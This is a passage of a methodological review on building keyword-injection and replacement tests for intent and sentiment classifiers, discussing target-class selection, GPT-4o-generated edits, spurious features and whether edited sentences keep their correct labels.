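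A further problem with choosing target classes by the overlap of CAP keywords is that CAP is meant to give less weight to words that close classes share. The plot of Banking77 errors used LIME keywords, which include many of these words. If CAP lowered "alarm" to 0.2 in both alarm intents and raised "set" and "check" to 0.5, and "wake" and "time" to 0.3, weighted overlap would fall from 0.33 to 0.11. If it removed "alarm" from both lists, the overlap would be 0, the same as between set_alarm and play_music. The better CAP works, the less its keyword overlap shows which classes are close. In practice, some shared words probably keep a fair amount of weight, as "alarm" did in the "check my alarm" calculation. Still, it would make more sense to find close classes with LIME keywords and then take the words to inject from the CAP lists.

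A tester could avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing the list of pairs. It would also help to draw some targets from each level of overlap and report accuracy for each level, because a single average over all pairs cannot show whether close targets are harder.

### The words that close classes do not share

One problem with choosing targets by overlap is that the words that make two classes close don't help with injection. Adding a second "alarm" to "Set an alarm for seven" doesn't favor query_alarm, because the word supports both intents equally. Only words that count more for the target class can mislead the classifier, and in the invented lists those are "check" and "time".

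The keywords that two intents don't share are also the words most likely to change what the user is asking for. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, observe that the main verb of a request usually gives the action and its direct object gives the topic. In "delete all the alarms", "alarms" is the topic, and "delete" distinguishes the request from one to set an alarm. When two intents share a topic, the unshared keywords are therefore often verbs, and a new main verb can easily turn one intent into the other.

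The best target classes share enough words with the source to start with a high score, and also have keywords of their own that fit into the sentence as side details. Two classes with identical keyword lists and weights would have an overlap of 1, making them the hardest possible pair by this measure, but a tester could not run a keyword test on them because no keyword would favor one over the other.

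Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya use ATIS, a dataset of questions about air travel that has separate intents for airlines and meals. "Find me an airline with a meal facility" belongs to the airline intent even though it contains "meal". "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver" belongs to the meal intent, but they report that a model misclassifies it as an airline question because that intent and the word "airline" are more common in the training data. The two intents are close and both sentences contain both words, but a reader can still tell the intents apart by how the words are used.

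Some pairs of classes are so close that even people confuse them. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya asked three language experts to identify a sentence's intent from only its main verb or other main predicate and the words that depend on it. The experts were right 96.3% of the time on ATIS and 97.8% on SNIPS, a dataset with seven broader intents. But all three assigned "Find song" to the intent for playing music, while the dataset's label was searching for creative works. According to the paper, even the full text of such sentences may not be enough to identify the labelled intent. A tester who selects the closest pairs will include some of these, and a wrong prediction on them is weak evidence that the classifier relies on keywords.

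### Other ways to choose targets

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier mistakes each class for every other class. For each source class, the tester can choose the most frequent wrong prediction as the target. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) uses a similar rule to decide which classes of a trained classifier need correcting. It ranks pairs of classes by their number of errors on validation data, which the classifier did not see in training. Counting errors also finds pairs that the classifier confuses for reasons other than shared words.

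Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, provide some evidence that a model's past errors are a better way to find close classes than embedding similarity. For each product from the online shop Flipkart, they used embedding similarity to narrow 351 categories down to ten, from which a language model chose one. The correct category was among the ten for 86% of products. They then added, for each of the ten, the category that the model had most often confused with it in either direction. This raised the figure to 98.1%, with 18 candidates on average. Taking the 20 most similar categories instead raised it to only 92.4%.

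However, an accurate classifier may make too few errors for this method. CLINC150 has 3,000 validation requests. If fine-tuned BERT matched its 96.9% test accuracy on them, it would make about 93 errors across 150 intents, so many intents would have none. Using the class with the second-highest score on each request would help, because every request has such a class even when the prediction is correct.

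Models also differ in which classes they confuse. Gupta, Giri and Talur tested four classifiers using class pairs and written rules based either on each classifier's own errors or on a fixed set of a larger model's errors. Three of the four did better with their own. This difference between models can make a keyword test unfair. If a tester chooses targets from the errors of an ordinarily trained RoBERTa, a RoBERTa trained by a new method could look more robust just because it confuses different classes. Choosing targets from the combined errors of several models outside the comparison would reduce this problem.

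Some classes receive misclassified examples from many others. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), a model put 20.1% of "pragmatic" inconsistencies, 15.6% of "referential" ones and 14.1% of those about specificity and scope into the "logical" category. If targets are chosen from a confusion matrix, such a class could become the target for many source classes, and the test would then cover only a small part of the label set. The paper also suggests that some of the confusion may come from ambiguous categories as well as from the model.

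Choosing targets by the similarity between class embeddings works even if a classifier makes no errors, and one set of embeddings gives the same targets for every model tested. It can also match "wake me up" with "set an alarm", which share no words. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* already computes these similarities for its maps and could have used them to choose targets. But Hu, Khosmood and Edalat (2024), in *Exploring Description-Augmented Dataless Intent Classification*, found that sentence embeddings tend to capture the topic of a request and the things it mentions more than the action. Embeddings would therefore probably place set_alarm near query_alarm but could miss an intent that shares only the action, such as one for adding a meeting to a calendar.

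Hu, Khosmood and Edalat use an entity-overlap matrix to reduce errors between intents that share entities. From a short description of each intent, they predict what its requests are likely to be about. The matrix has a 1 for each pair of intents that share at least one of these things and a 0 for every other pair. For example, AddToPlaylist and PlayMusic get a 1 because both can involve songs. When any two of the three most likely intents for a request overlap, the method gives extra weight to a version of the request with the object hidden, so that the action counts for more. Together with paraphrasing, this cut errors between intents with shared entities by 19% on average.

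The matrix has only two values, so it cannot rank close classes, and Hu and colleagues did not design it for choosing adversarial targets. It also selects the pairs that differ mainly in their verbs, where injection is most likely to change the request. Intents that share an action but not an object are often easier to use. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya give "Set up a meeting for 9 AM tomorrow" as a calendar request, and "meeting" fits easily into an alarm request as a side detail, as in "Set an alarm for 8 AM, an hour before my meeting." The alarm request already shares "set" with the calendar class, and adding "meeting" does not change the main verb or its object.

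## How are the test sentences made?

Testers make each edited sentence from a source sentence, a target class and that class's keywords. Early researchers did this with simple rules and a lot of manual work. The central study uses GPT-4o, which should produce more natural sentences but gives the tester less control over what else changes.

### From spam to neural networks

By 2005, spammers were already injecting their messages with keywords that filters had learned to associate with legitimate email. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied two filters that add up a weight for each word, like the invented alarm classifier. They estimated that an attacker who knew nothing about the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 112 words for one filter or 149 for the other. The best words were common in news articles or online discussions but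 rare in spam. An attacker who could send the filter over 60,000 test messages could find stronger words and would need only 29 or 9. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, since a lot of spam already contained them. Lowd and Meek also suggested that an attacker could disguise the added words by using a language model to turn them into sentences.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, used the same idea against neural networks. Their main classifier reads a short description of something, character by character, and assigns it to one of 14 classes such as Company, Building or Film. They found the keywords of each class with gradients:

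1. For each training text, compute how strongly the classifier's error would react to a change in each character.
2. Mark the 50 characters with the largest gradients.
3. Treat a word as "hot" if it contains at least three marked characters, and join neighboring hot words into phrases.
4. Count the hot phrases in each class. The most frequent are the class's "hot training phrases".

For the Building class, the top three phrases were "historic", "building" and "church". The top ten also included "is a" and "is", probably because the last step counts phrases within a class without comparing their frequency in other classes.

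Liang and colleagues decided where to put a phrase by running the same gradient calculation on the text they wanted to change, to find which of its phrases mattered most to the current prediction. In a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange, one such phrase began with "principal stock exchange of Uganda". Inserting "historic" just before it changed the prediction from Company, at 99.7% confidence, to Building, at 88.6%. The rest of the text covers the exchange's founding, regulator and first listing, so it clearly still describes an organisation.

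They did the same to a classifier of film reviews that reads whole words. A favorable review of *Spider-Man* compared it with the blockbusters of "last summer". Changing this to "last boring summer" moved the prediction from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative, although "boring" describes the summer, not the film.

Inserting several separate keywords would make a text hard to read, so Liang and colleagues often put them in an added fact. After the name of a record label in the description of an album, they added "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea". They found this true fact by searching the web for the label's name together with keywords of the Company class. The addition changed the classifier's prediction from Album to Company. When they couldn't find a suitable fact, they made one up. The classifier labeled a description of a light aircraft as Film after they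 added that the plane "has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe". They avoided made-up facts that a reader could disprove online.

Inserting keywords was often not enough on its own. Liang and colleagues list 26 successful edits, including 13 that moved a single text about a means of transportation into each of the other classes. Only six of the 26 used insertion alone. The rest either combined insertion with deleting or altering words, such as misspelling "film" as "flim", or inserted no keyword at all.

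Twenty-three students then classified ten original and ten edited texts. They were right 94.2% of the time on the originals and 94.8% on the edited ones, so the edits had not hidden the correct class. They also tried to mark the edits, but only 12 of the 240 places they marked had been changed.

This is good evidence that one well-placed word can mislead a neural network while people hardly notice it. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers tailored each edit to the classifier they were attacking. Each text also took about 15 minutes to edit, partly by hand. CLINC150 has 4,500 test requests, so injecting words for three target classes into each would produce 13,500 sentences and take 3,375 hours at that speed.

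### Replacing words by rule

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the editing and used replacement as well as insertion. They used keywords that can be praise in one genre of film and criticism in another. For example, "The movie was hilarious" is a compliment to a comedy but a complaint about a horror film. A classifier that ignores genre learns only the word's overall association, which for "hilarious" is positive.

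For each review, they look for words that meet two conditions:

- across all genres, the word is typical of the opposite class;
- within the review's own genre, it is typical of the review's own class.

Adding "hilarious" to a negative review of a horror film should mislead the classifier, but someone who knows the genre would still read the review as negative. This is a clever way to keep the label correct, although it needs a dataset with subcategories in which the same word has a different significance.

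Like TextFooler, the program starts with the most influential word and stops when the prediction flips. If the word is an adverb, the program deletes it. Otherwise, it chooses from a pool of genre keywords, synonyms and misspellings that are also real words, picking the replacement that should weaken the current prediction most. If the old word is an adjective and the new one is an adverb, the program keeps the adjective and inserts the adverb before it. A genre keyword can replace a word only if both are the same part of speech.

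On reviews of action films, comedies and dramas, the classifier's accuracy fell from 74.53% to 32.55% when the program used genre keywords, and to 57.31% when it didn't. These figures probably understate how many predictions changed, because the program also tries to flip wrong predictions, and with only two classes, flipping a wrong prediction makes it correct. Samanta and Mehta report that they converted 90.64% of the test reviews using genre keywords and 42.76% without them.

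Replacing words made at least some of the printed examples awkward or wrong. "Plotless comedy" became "plotless funny", and in a tweet "charger broke" became "charger damage". "A real winner" became "a real whiner", which is grammatical but turns praise into an insult. The part-of-speech rule applies only to genre keywords, so it doesn't stop every bad replacement. An automatic measure gave the edited reviews an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals, where 1 means identical, so a high average can hide obvious errors.

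### How GPT-4o writes the sentences

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* replaces these rules with a written request to GPT-4o. For each test sentence and target class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fill in a prompt with the sentence, its class, the name of the target class, the target's keywords and example sentences from the target class.
2. For injection, ask GPT-4o to add one or two keywords without making the target intent too obvious. The new text should keep the original meaning as far as possible and sound natural.
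3. For replacement, ask it to swap the keywords of the sentence's own class for those of the target class, and optionally to add more. The new text should keep the sentence structure, so that a question stays a question, and should be coherent and realistic.
4. Tell GPT-4o to return only the edited text.

In an invented example in the style of Banking77, the request "My new card still hasn't arrived, can you track it?" belongs to an intent for late cards. The target is the intent for lost or stolen cards, whose keywords are "lost", "stolen" and "freeze".

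- Injection: "My new card still hasn't arrived, can you track it? I lost the letter with the delivery date."
- Replacement: "My new card has been stolen, can you freeze it?"

The injected sentence is still about a late card, but the replaced one is now a report of a theft, because GPT-4o is instructed in the replacement prompt to make the text fit the new class.

The replacement prompt doesn't list the keywords of the source class, so GPT-4o has to choose which words to remove. In the example, it would have to identify "arrived" and "track" as the keywords. The CAP scores therefore determine only the words GPT-4o adds. If it removes different words, the edited sentence could still contain the keyword the classifier relies on most.

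The prompts are also confusingly worded. The replacement prompt begins with an instruction to replace the original keywords with target-class ones, but its list of requirements reverses this. GPT-4o probably followed the first instruction, because it receives only the target's keywords. The injection prompt has a similar problem, as it refers to keywords "from the source class" where the intended class is evidently the one that supplies the new words. Some outputs may be wrong as a result. The paper doesn't report a human check of the sentences, the version of GPT-4o, or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

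### Fixed rules or a language model?

Rules give the tester the most control. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, used them to insert one word, "honestly", into restaurant and other reviews from Yelp. They first deleted every existing "honestly" from the data. They then put the word at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, with a probability that depended on the review's rating:

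| Rating | Training set and normal test set | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

A classifier that has learned to link "honestly" with high ratings does well on the normal test set and badly on the reversed one, as BERT did. The two test sets differ only in where "honestly" appears, so nothing else can explain the difference. Multiplying the training probabilities by 0.8 or 0.6 weakens the link by a known amount. But the researchers added this shortcut themselves, as Bastings and colleagues did with their made-up tokens, so the test cannot reveal a shortcut they did not know about.

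Zhou and colleagues made the insertion less repetitive in two ways. In one version, they drew the inserted text from 15 expressions such as "to be honest" and "frankly speaking". In the other, they began each review with "I wrote this review in", followed by a country or a city, and linked countries to high ratings and cities to low ones. The test sets used places absent from the training set, so a model could not succeed by memorising names.

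"Honestly" fits at the start of almost any sentence in a review, but few intent keywords are so flexible. A rule that puts "check" at the start of "Set an alarm for seven" produces the ungrammatical "Check set an alarm for seven". A template such as "so I can check the" plus a noun would help with verbs, but a tester would need different templates for "overdraft" and "stolen". The main reason to use a language model is that it can write a new clause for each keyword and request.

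However, a language model may change more than the tester wants. Suppose "time" adds 0.5 points to query_alarm in the invented classifier. "Set an alarm for seven so I have time for breakfast" scores 3 for set_alarm and 2.5 for query_alarm, so the prediction stays correct. If the language model also rewrites the opening as "I need an alarm for seven", the sentence loses the point for "set". Then set_alarm scores only 2, and the prediction flips to query_alarm. A tester who looked only at the injected keyword would attribute the whole change to "time".

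Zhou and colleagues had Llama2-70b, a large language model from Meta, rewrite reviews in a formal or casual style, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. A tight limit on output length could cut off long reviews, while a generous one led the model to add irrelevant text to short reviews. The researchers expected clearly positive reviews to stay positive but acknowledged that the label of a middling review might change.

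Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the rewritten reviews from 1 to 5. For similarity of attitude, which matters most to the rating, the formal versions of the Yelp training reviews averaged 4.10 and the Shakespearean ones 4.12. They consider this high quality, but a 4 on their scale means "75% similar", so the typical rewrite may have changed the attitude noticeably. The Hemingway versions averaged 5.00 on three of the four questions and 4.00 on the other. This suggests that GPT-4 gave nearly every text the same grade on each question, in which case the check would miss many individual errors.

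Another problem with replacement is that the new word may be much rarer than the old one. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compared four automated attacks with edits that 43 crowd workers made to film reviews. TextFooler's replacements were typically about 12 times rarer than the original words, compared with about 1.8 times for the human edits. A classifier has seen few examples of a rare word, so it might fail on one for reasons unrelated to the class the word came from.

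The attack that used BERT to suggest replacements chose words furthest in meaning from the originals. The average distance between old and new words was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for TextFooler and 0.47 for people (0 means that the two words have the same direction in the embedding space). A replacement can fit its sentence well and still change the meaning. However, Mozes and colleagues cite their earlier finding that human and automated edits are about equally natural and grammatical once both have passed a check for these qualities. Their dataset has only 170 human-written examples, far fewer than a full keyword test needs.

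The position of a change also depends on the language model unless the tester specifies it. In the film reviews, the crowd workers and two of the automated attacks mostly changed words near the beginning and end, while the other two attacks spread their changes evenly. The central study's prompts don't specify position, so if GPT-4o tends to put injected keywords in a clause at the end, the test mainly measures how classifiers handle words at the end of a request.

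A program that follows fixed rules and saves its random seed will produce the same sentences every time. A language model may give a different answer to the same prompt, and a low temperature reduces this variation without always removing it. The provider of a hosted model such as GPT-4o can also change or withdraw the version the tester used. Publishing the finished sentences lets other researchers test new classifiers on the same set, even if nobody can generate it again.

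Combining the two methods would avoid most of these problems for injection. The language model writes only a clause that contains the keyword, and a program adds it to the unchanged request. For replacement, the tester can mark the words to remove, and a program can reject any output that changes other words. This check rules out some natural-sounding sentences, because a new verb sometimes requires a different preposition. The tester could allow such changes and log each one.

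### A recipe

1. **Fix the inputs first.** Settle the keyword lists and class pairs using only the training data, and save them. Skip a keyword if the source sentence already contains it.
2. **Decide how much to change.** Use one keyword per sentence to begin with, so that a flip is easier to explain, and vary its position on purpose.
3. **Write the edits.** Give the language model the keyword, the request and any words it should remove. Have a program check that the keyword is present and the protected words are unchanged.
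4. **Make a neutral version of each injected sentence.** Replace the keyword with a word typical of no class and keep everything else. "So I can check the oven" might become "so I can empty the oven". "Oven" could itself point to a cooking intent, but it is in both versions. Test the neutral words against the training data, since the random words in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment turned out not to be neutral.
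5. **Ask people to label the results** without telling them the original class.
6. **Freeze the set before testing.** Do not use a classifier in the comparison to choose among drafts. Keeping only the drafts that fool it would make that classifier look worse than the others.

The neutral version is especially important for short requests. Adding "so I can check the oven" to "Set an alarm for seven" more than doubles its length. A classifier could misclassify the longer request because of its length alone, in which case it should also misclassify the neutral version.

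For each edit, the log should contain enough information to trace a flipped prediction back to a particular change. An entry for the oven sentence could look like this:

| What to log | Example |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | Set an alarm for seven |
| Source and target class | set_alarm, query_alarm |
| Type of edit | Injection |
| Keyword added, with its rank in the target's list | check, 1st |
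| Keywords removed | None |
| Position of the keyword | Word 9 of 11 |
| Edited sentence | Set an alarm for seven so I can check the oven |
| Other words added | so, I, can, the, oven |
| Other words removed | None |
| Neutral version | Set an alarm for seven so I can empty the oven |
| How it was written | Model and version, full prompt, temperature, date |
| Rejected drafts, with reasons | 1, keyword missing |
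| Readers' labels | set_alarm, set_alarm, set_alarm |

The tester should also log the requests for which no draft passed the checks. If most failures involve the closest pairs of classes, the finished test set will be easier than the list of pairs suggests.

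## When is a keyword spurious, and does the correct label survive the edit?

A prediction that changes after an edit is a mistake only if the correct label has stayed the same. It is hard to say which keywords are spurious because a word's bearing on the label depends on the sentence. For example, "check" is misleading in the oven sentence but determines the correct label in "Check an alarm for seven".

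### Should one word ever predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that in a task meant to require an understanding of language, no single word should carry any information about the label. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one word. Their example is "amazing", which appears mostly in favorable film reviews. People also use it sarcastically or after "not", so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the link is useful to someone who only wants an accurate classifier, but they object to treating that accuracy as evidence of understanding.

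They model such links as a result of how people choose examples. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in favorable and unfavorable reviews, but the dataset's builder rejects a share r of the unfavorable ones containing it. Among the remaining reviews with "amazing", the favorable share is 1 ÷ (2 − r), or two-thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the estimate of two-thirds more precise but does not move the share back toward half.

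Intent datasets can't come close to this standard. Suppose that 90 of the 100 training requests for an alarm intent in CLINC150 contain "alarm". For the word to carry no information about the intent, each of the other 149 intents would also need 90 requests with "alarm", so 13,500 of the 15,000 training requests would contain it. Alternatively, the alarm requests would have to avoid the word almost entirely, but neither dataset would resemble what people say to an assistant.

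Gardner and colleagues allow an exception in a footnote about grammar. A phrase starting with "with" can belong to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". But a phrase starting with "of" almost never belongs to the verb "have" in current English, so they don't regard the strong link between "have" followed by "of" and the noun reading as an artifact. The link between "alarm" and the alarm intents as a group seems closer to this case than to that of "amazing".

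Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word changes the label. If most reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the label positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult, so a classifier that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail on reviews by other reviewers.

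Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that a word can predict the label without affecting it, and vice versa. In one version, the reviews are about pizza or sushi, and a fraction (1 + α)/2 of the pizza reviews are positive, where α sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise. If α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes the correct label. In another version, "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. "Great" then doesn't predict the label, but replacing it with "disappointing" always flips the label.

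"Set" could behave like "great". If people used it as often in questions such as "what alarms i have set" as in requests for new alarms, it would rank low for both intents in corpus statistics, even though it is the word that makes "set an alarm" a request for a new one.

Eisenstein concludes that nobody can call a word spurious without knowing something about the task. Statistics can supply candidates, but a person has to decide that, for example, actors' names should not affect whether a film review is positive. This seems right, so a tester cannot leave the decision to the program that makes the keyword lists.

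*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious feature, which is useful for keyword tests. Some, like "pizza", are irrelevant to the label. Others are necessary but not sufficient, so removing them can change the label, but adding them doesn't guarantee a particular label. The paper argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Earlier work proposed training models so that spurious features don't affect their predictions. This makes sense for "pizza", but a model that ignored "check" would misread many requests.

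All three alarm words are necessary in some sentences and insufficient in others:

| Word | A request that depends on it | A request with the word but a different intent |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | "Set an alarm for seven" (with "meeting", a calendar request) | "Play jazz until my alarm goes off" |
| set | "Set my alarm for seven" (with "check", a query) | "what alarms i have set" |
| check | "Check my alarm" (with "set", a request to set it) | "Set an alarm for seven so I can check the oven" |

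None of them is necessary in every alarm request, as "wake me up at nine am on friday" shows.

Replacement is easier to get wrong than injection because it removes words that may be necessary for the correct label. Injection leaves those words in place and tests whether a classifier treats the added word as sufficient for a label when it isn't.

A list of spurious words for an intent dataset therefore doesn't make much sense. A tester can call a word spurious only as it is used in a particular sentence.

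In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tried to sort whole words into genuine and spurious ones automatically. They took the words with the highest attention scores in a sentiment classifier and looked for those that mattered in one dataset but not in another. "Spielberg", for example, can matter in film reviews but is unlikely to help with restaurant reviews. This measure would also flag genuine sentiment words such as "delicious", so they then replaced each suspect word with synonyms and measured the change in accuracy. Replacing a genuine word should have little effect because the meaning stays about the same. In one product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive, so they counted "bread" as a shortcut.

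Neither step works well for intents. "Overdraft" matters only where people talk about banking, so comparing with another dataset would make it look as suspicious as "delicious". The synonym step would count "set" as a shortcut for the invented alarm classifier, because that classifier hasn't learned the word "program", even though "set" is a good reason to predict set_alarm.

### Does the model use the word?

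Whether a model *should* use a word is a matter of judgment, but whether it *does* is something an experiment can test. *UNMASK* describes one of the more careful procedures:

1. GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any text.
2. A program keeps the patterns that have a statistical link to a label in two separate parts of the data.
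3. The program then looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different label. If the classifier doesn't predict the linked label unusually often there, the pattern is out.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the result without seeing the intended label. Rejected drafts go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
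5. The program compares the classifier's probability for the linked label before and after the edit. The pattern counts as used if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

The main experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. The procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and these were the same in all three training runs. One confirmed pattern was an overlap of more than two words between the two sentences, which is associated with entailment. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points on average. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

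The three patterns that only BERT used all involve words such as "no", "never" and "always". BERT and RoBERTa are closely related and were trained on the same pairs, but they learned to use different cues. This is another reason to doubt tests of RoBERTa that use keywords from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The one pattern that neither model passed had the strongest statistical link of all ten. It paired a word such as "always" or "every" in the first sentence with one such as "never" or "no" in the second. The paper treats this as a sign that models don't necessarily use even a strong correlation. That is true in general, but this case is weak support for it, because removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as for some confirmed patterns, and there were only 27 usable edits. By the paper's calculation, a test this small had only about a one-in-three chance of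 detecting an effect of the size measured in BERT.

The size of each confirmed effect is also an upper limit on what that pattern contributes by itself, because GPT-4o often removed several patterns from a text at once.

### The puzzling result on sentiment

*UNMASK* also reports a test on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, with very different results. The patterns were words strongly linked to a label, such as "terrible" and "worst", or "superb" and "excellent". There were enough texts to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and the procedure confirmed none of them. Removing the words changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average.

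According to the paper, this is expected, because reviews express their labels through sentiment words, whereas the number of words two sentences share has no logical connection to whether one entails the other.

This is a good argument that "terrible" isn't spurious, but it doesn't explain why removing the word made no difference. If a classifier rightly relies on "terrible", removing the word should weaken its prediction. An appendix gives another explanation, that models have "learned to ignore" these correlations. It is hard to see how a model could ignore words that are the main evidence for the label.

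The paper's results on toxic comments count against the argument about expression. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" express toxicity about as directly as "terrible" expresses dislike. Yet removing them lowered BERT's probability for the toxic class by 66.8 points, the largest effect among the ten patterns tested.

There is also some evidence that sentiment classifiers use sentiment words. When Wang and colleagues ranked words by attention in a classifier for SST-2, the top ones included "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". In *UNMASK*, erasing the information about the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal representations cut its accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22%. Neither finding is conclusive, because attention is only indirect evidence of use, and the erasure, as *UNMASK* acknowledges, probably destroyed information about sentiment in general.

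A simpler explanation is that the edited reviews still contained plenty of other evidence of sentiment. GPT-4o had to remove "terrible" and keep the review negative, so the new text needed other negative language. IMDB reviews also average 231 words, and most probably contain several signs of what the reviewer thought. Wang and colleagues would expect a prediction to survive this sort of rewording when the removed word is genuine. The zeros are therefore good evidence that BERT doesn't depend on those exact words when the text expresses their meaning another way.

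They don't show that the words have no effect when the meaning is absent. Testing that would require putting "terrible" into a favorable review without making it less favorable, for instance by saying that the hero survives a terrible storm. Liang and colleagues flipped the predicted label of a favorable review this way with "last boring summer", although they used a different classifier. Removal and injection tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same word.

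These results depend on the edits preserving the correct labels. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, five for each pattern, and judged that 94 had kept the label (45 of 50 sentence pairs and 49 of 50 online comments). The failures among the pairs were borderline, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely". With only 50 pairs checked, the true rate for pairs could plausibly be between 79% and 96%.

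Nobody audited the sentiment edits, and only five of the audited edits were for the insult pattern. More checks of the insult edits would be useful, because if removing "idiot" often makes a comment non-toxic, the classifier is right to lower its predicted probability of toxicity.

### Which label do the central study's sentences have?

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* states in its main text that injection leaves the true label unchanged, so a robust model should still predict the original class. The GPT-4o prompt opens with the same aim but later requires that the text be "still classified as the target class". The prompt doesn't define "target class" and has fields only for an "original class" and an "adversarial class", but the word "still" suggests that it means the original class.

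In the replacement prompt, however, the "new target class" can only be the adversarial one, so the two prompts use the same term for opposite classes. Their wording has other mix-ups too, and some of the injected sentences could be genuine requests for the adversarial intent.

The wording of the replacement prompt is a bigger problem. According to the main text, replacement is meant to mislead the model toward the adversarial label, which only makes sense if that label is wrong. But GPT-4o's instructions are to make sure the text is "classified into the new target class". The easiest way to follow them is to write a request that really belongs to the new class, as in the earlier stolen-card example.

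The paper doesn't say whether it scores these sentences against the original label or the new one. It also gives only one adversarial accuracy for each model and dataset, so readers can't exclude the replaced sentences from the score.

Scoring the classifier against the new label could let it do well by following the keywords, which is the behavior the test is meant to catch. But scoring it against the original label can count a correct answer as an error.

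Replacing "set" with "check" in the request "Set my alarm for seven" gives "Check my alarm for seven", whose correct label is query_alarm. We can compare three classifiers on this sentence and the oven sentence: the invented word counter from earlier, one that predicts set_alarm whenever a request mentions an alarm and a time, and one that labels requests as accurately as a careful human reader.

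| Classifier | "Set an alarm for seven so I can check the oven" | "Check my alarm for seven" |
|---|---|---|
| Word counter | query_alarm (wrong) | query_alarm (right) |
| Alarm-and-time rule | set_alarm (right) | set_alarm (wrong) |
| Careful reader | set_alarm (right) | query_alarm (right) |

If the tester grades both sentences against the original label, set_alarm, the alarm-and-time rule scores two out of two. The careful reader scores one, because the tester marks its correct answer to "Check my alarm for seven" as an error. The word counter scores zero. The test exposes the word counter, but it ranks a very crude rule above a reader that understands the sentences.

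Suppose that half of a test set consists of sentences with replaced keywords, and that the replacement changed the intent of half of those. A perfect classifier would then score 75% against the original labels, so some of every model's apparent weakness would come from the test set.

Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between models. If an edit changes a sentence's intent but the label stays the same, a model is scored as correct for predicting the old intent. A training method could therefore raise the score by making a model less sensitive to what the user is asking. It could also raise the score by making the model rely less on spurious keywords, and the tester would need correct labels to tell which had happened.

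### Requests with two intents

Some edited sentences have no single correct label. "Set an alarm for seven and check whether the one for six is still on" contains two requests, and a classifier that outputs one intent can label only one of them. A prediction of query_alarm isn't a sign of a shortcut here.

A small word often determines whether the correct label survives the edit. "So I can check the oven" gives the user's reason for wanting an alarm, while "and check the oven" could be an instruction to a smart oven. In "Set an alarm for seven, I need to check the one for six", it isn't clear who should do the checking.

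Injection can produce a sentence that fits two labels, whether the classes are close or distant. A keyword from a close class tends to fit the situation so well that readers may disagree about the label. Given "My new card still hasn't arrived, and I think someone has stolen it", one reader might choose the intent for late cards and another the intent for stolen cards. A keyword from a distant class may have no natural place in the request, so the easiest way to include it is to add a second request, as in "Book a flight to Boston and check my bank balance".

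The central study's instruction not to make the target intent too obvious should prevent the clearest cases. An edited text could still hint at that intent, though, and this may be enough to make readers disagree about the correct label.

A tester could accept either label for a request with two intents, but this would count a classifier as correct even when it relied on the added keyword. It is better to leave such requests out of a keyword test, though they could still be useful for testing systems that can return more than one intent.

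### Checking the labels

The main remedy is the blind labelling in the recipe above. With 150 intents, readers can't read the full list for every sentence, so the tester can offer a shorter one in random order, with the source class, the target class, a few similar classes, "more than one of these" and "unclear". If the list contained only the source and the target, readers would have to assign even a doubtful sentence to one of them.

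Readers should also label some of the unedited requests, because the dataset's labels can be wrong or debatable. If they disagree with 5% of the original labels, a similar disagreement rate on the edited sentences is little evidence that the edits changed the correct label. With two target classes and both kinds of edit, one mislabelled Banking77 request produces four mislabelled test sentences, so it is best to remove such requests before editing.

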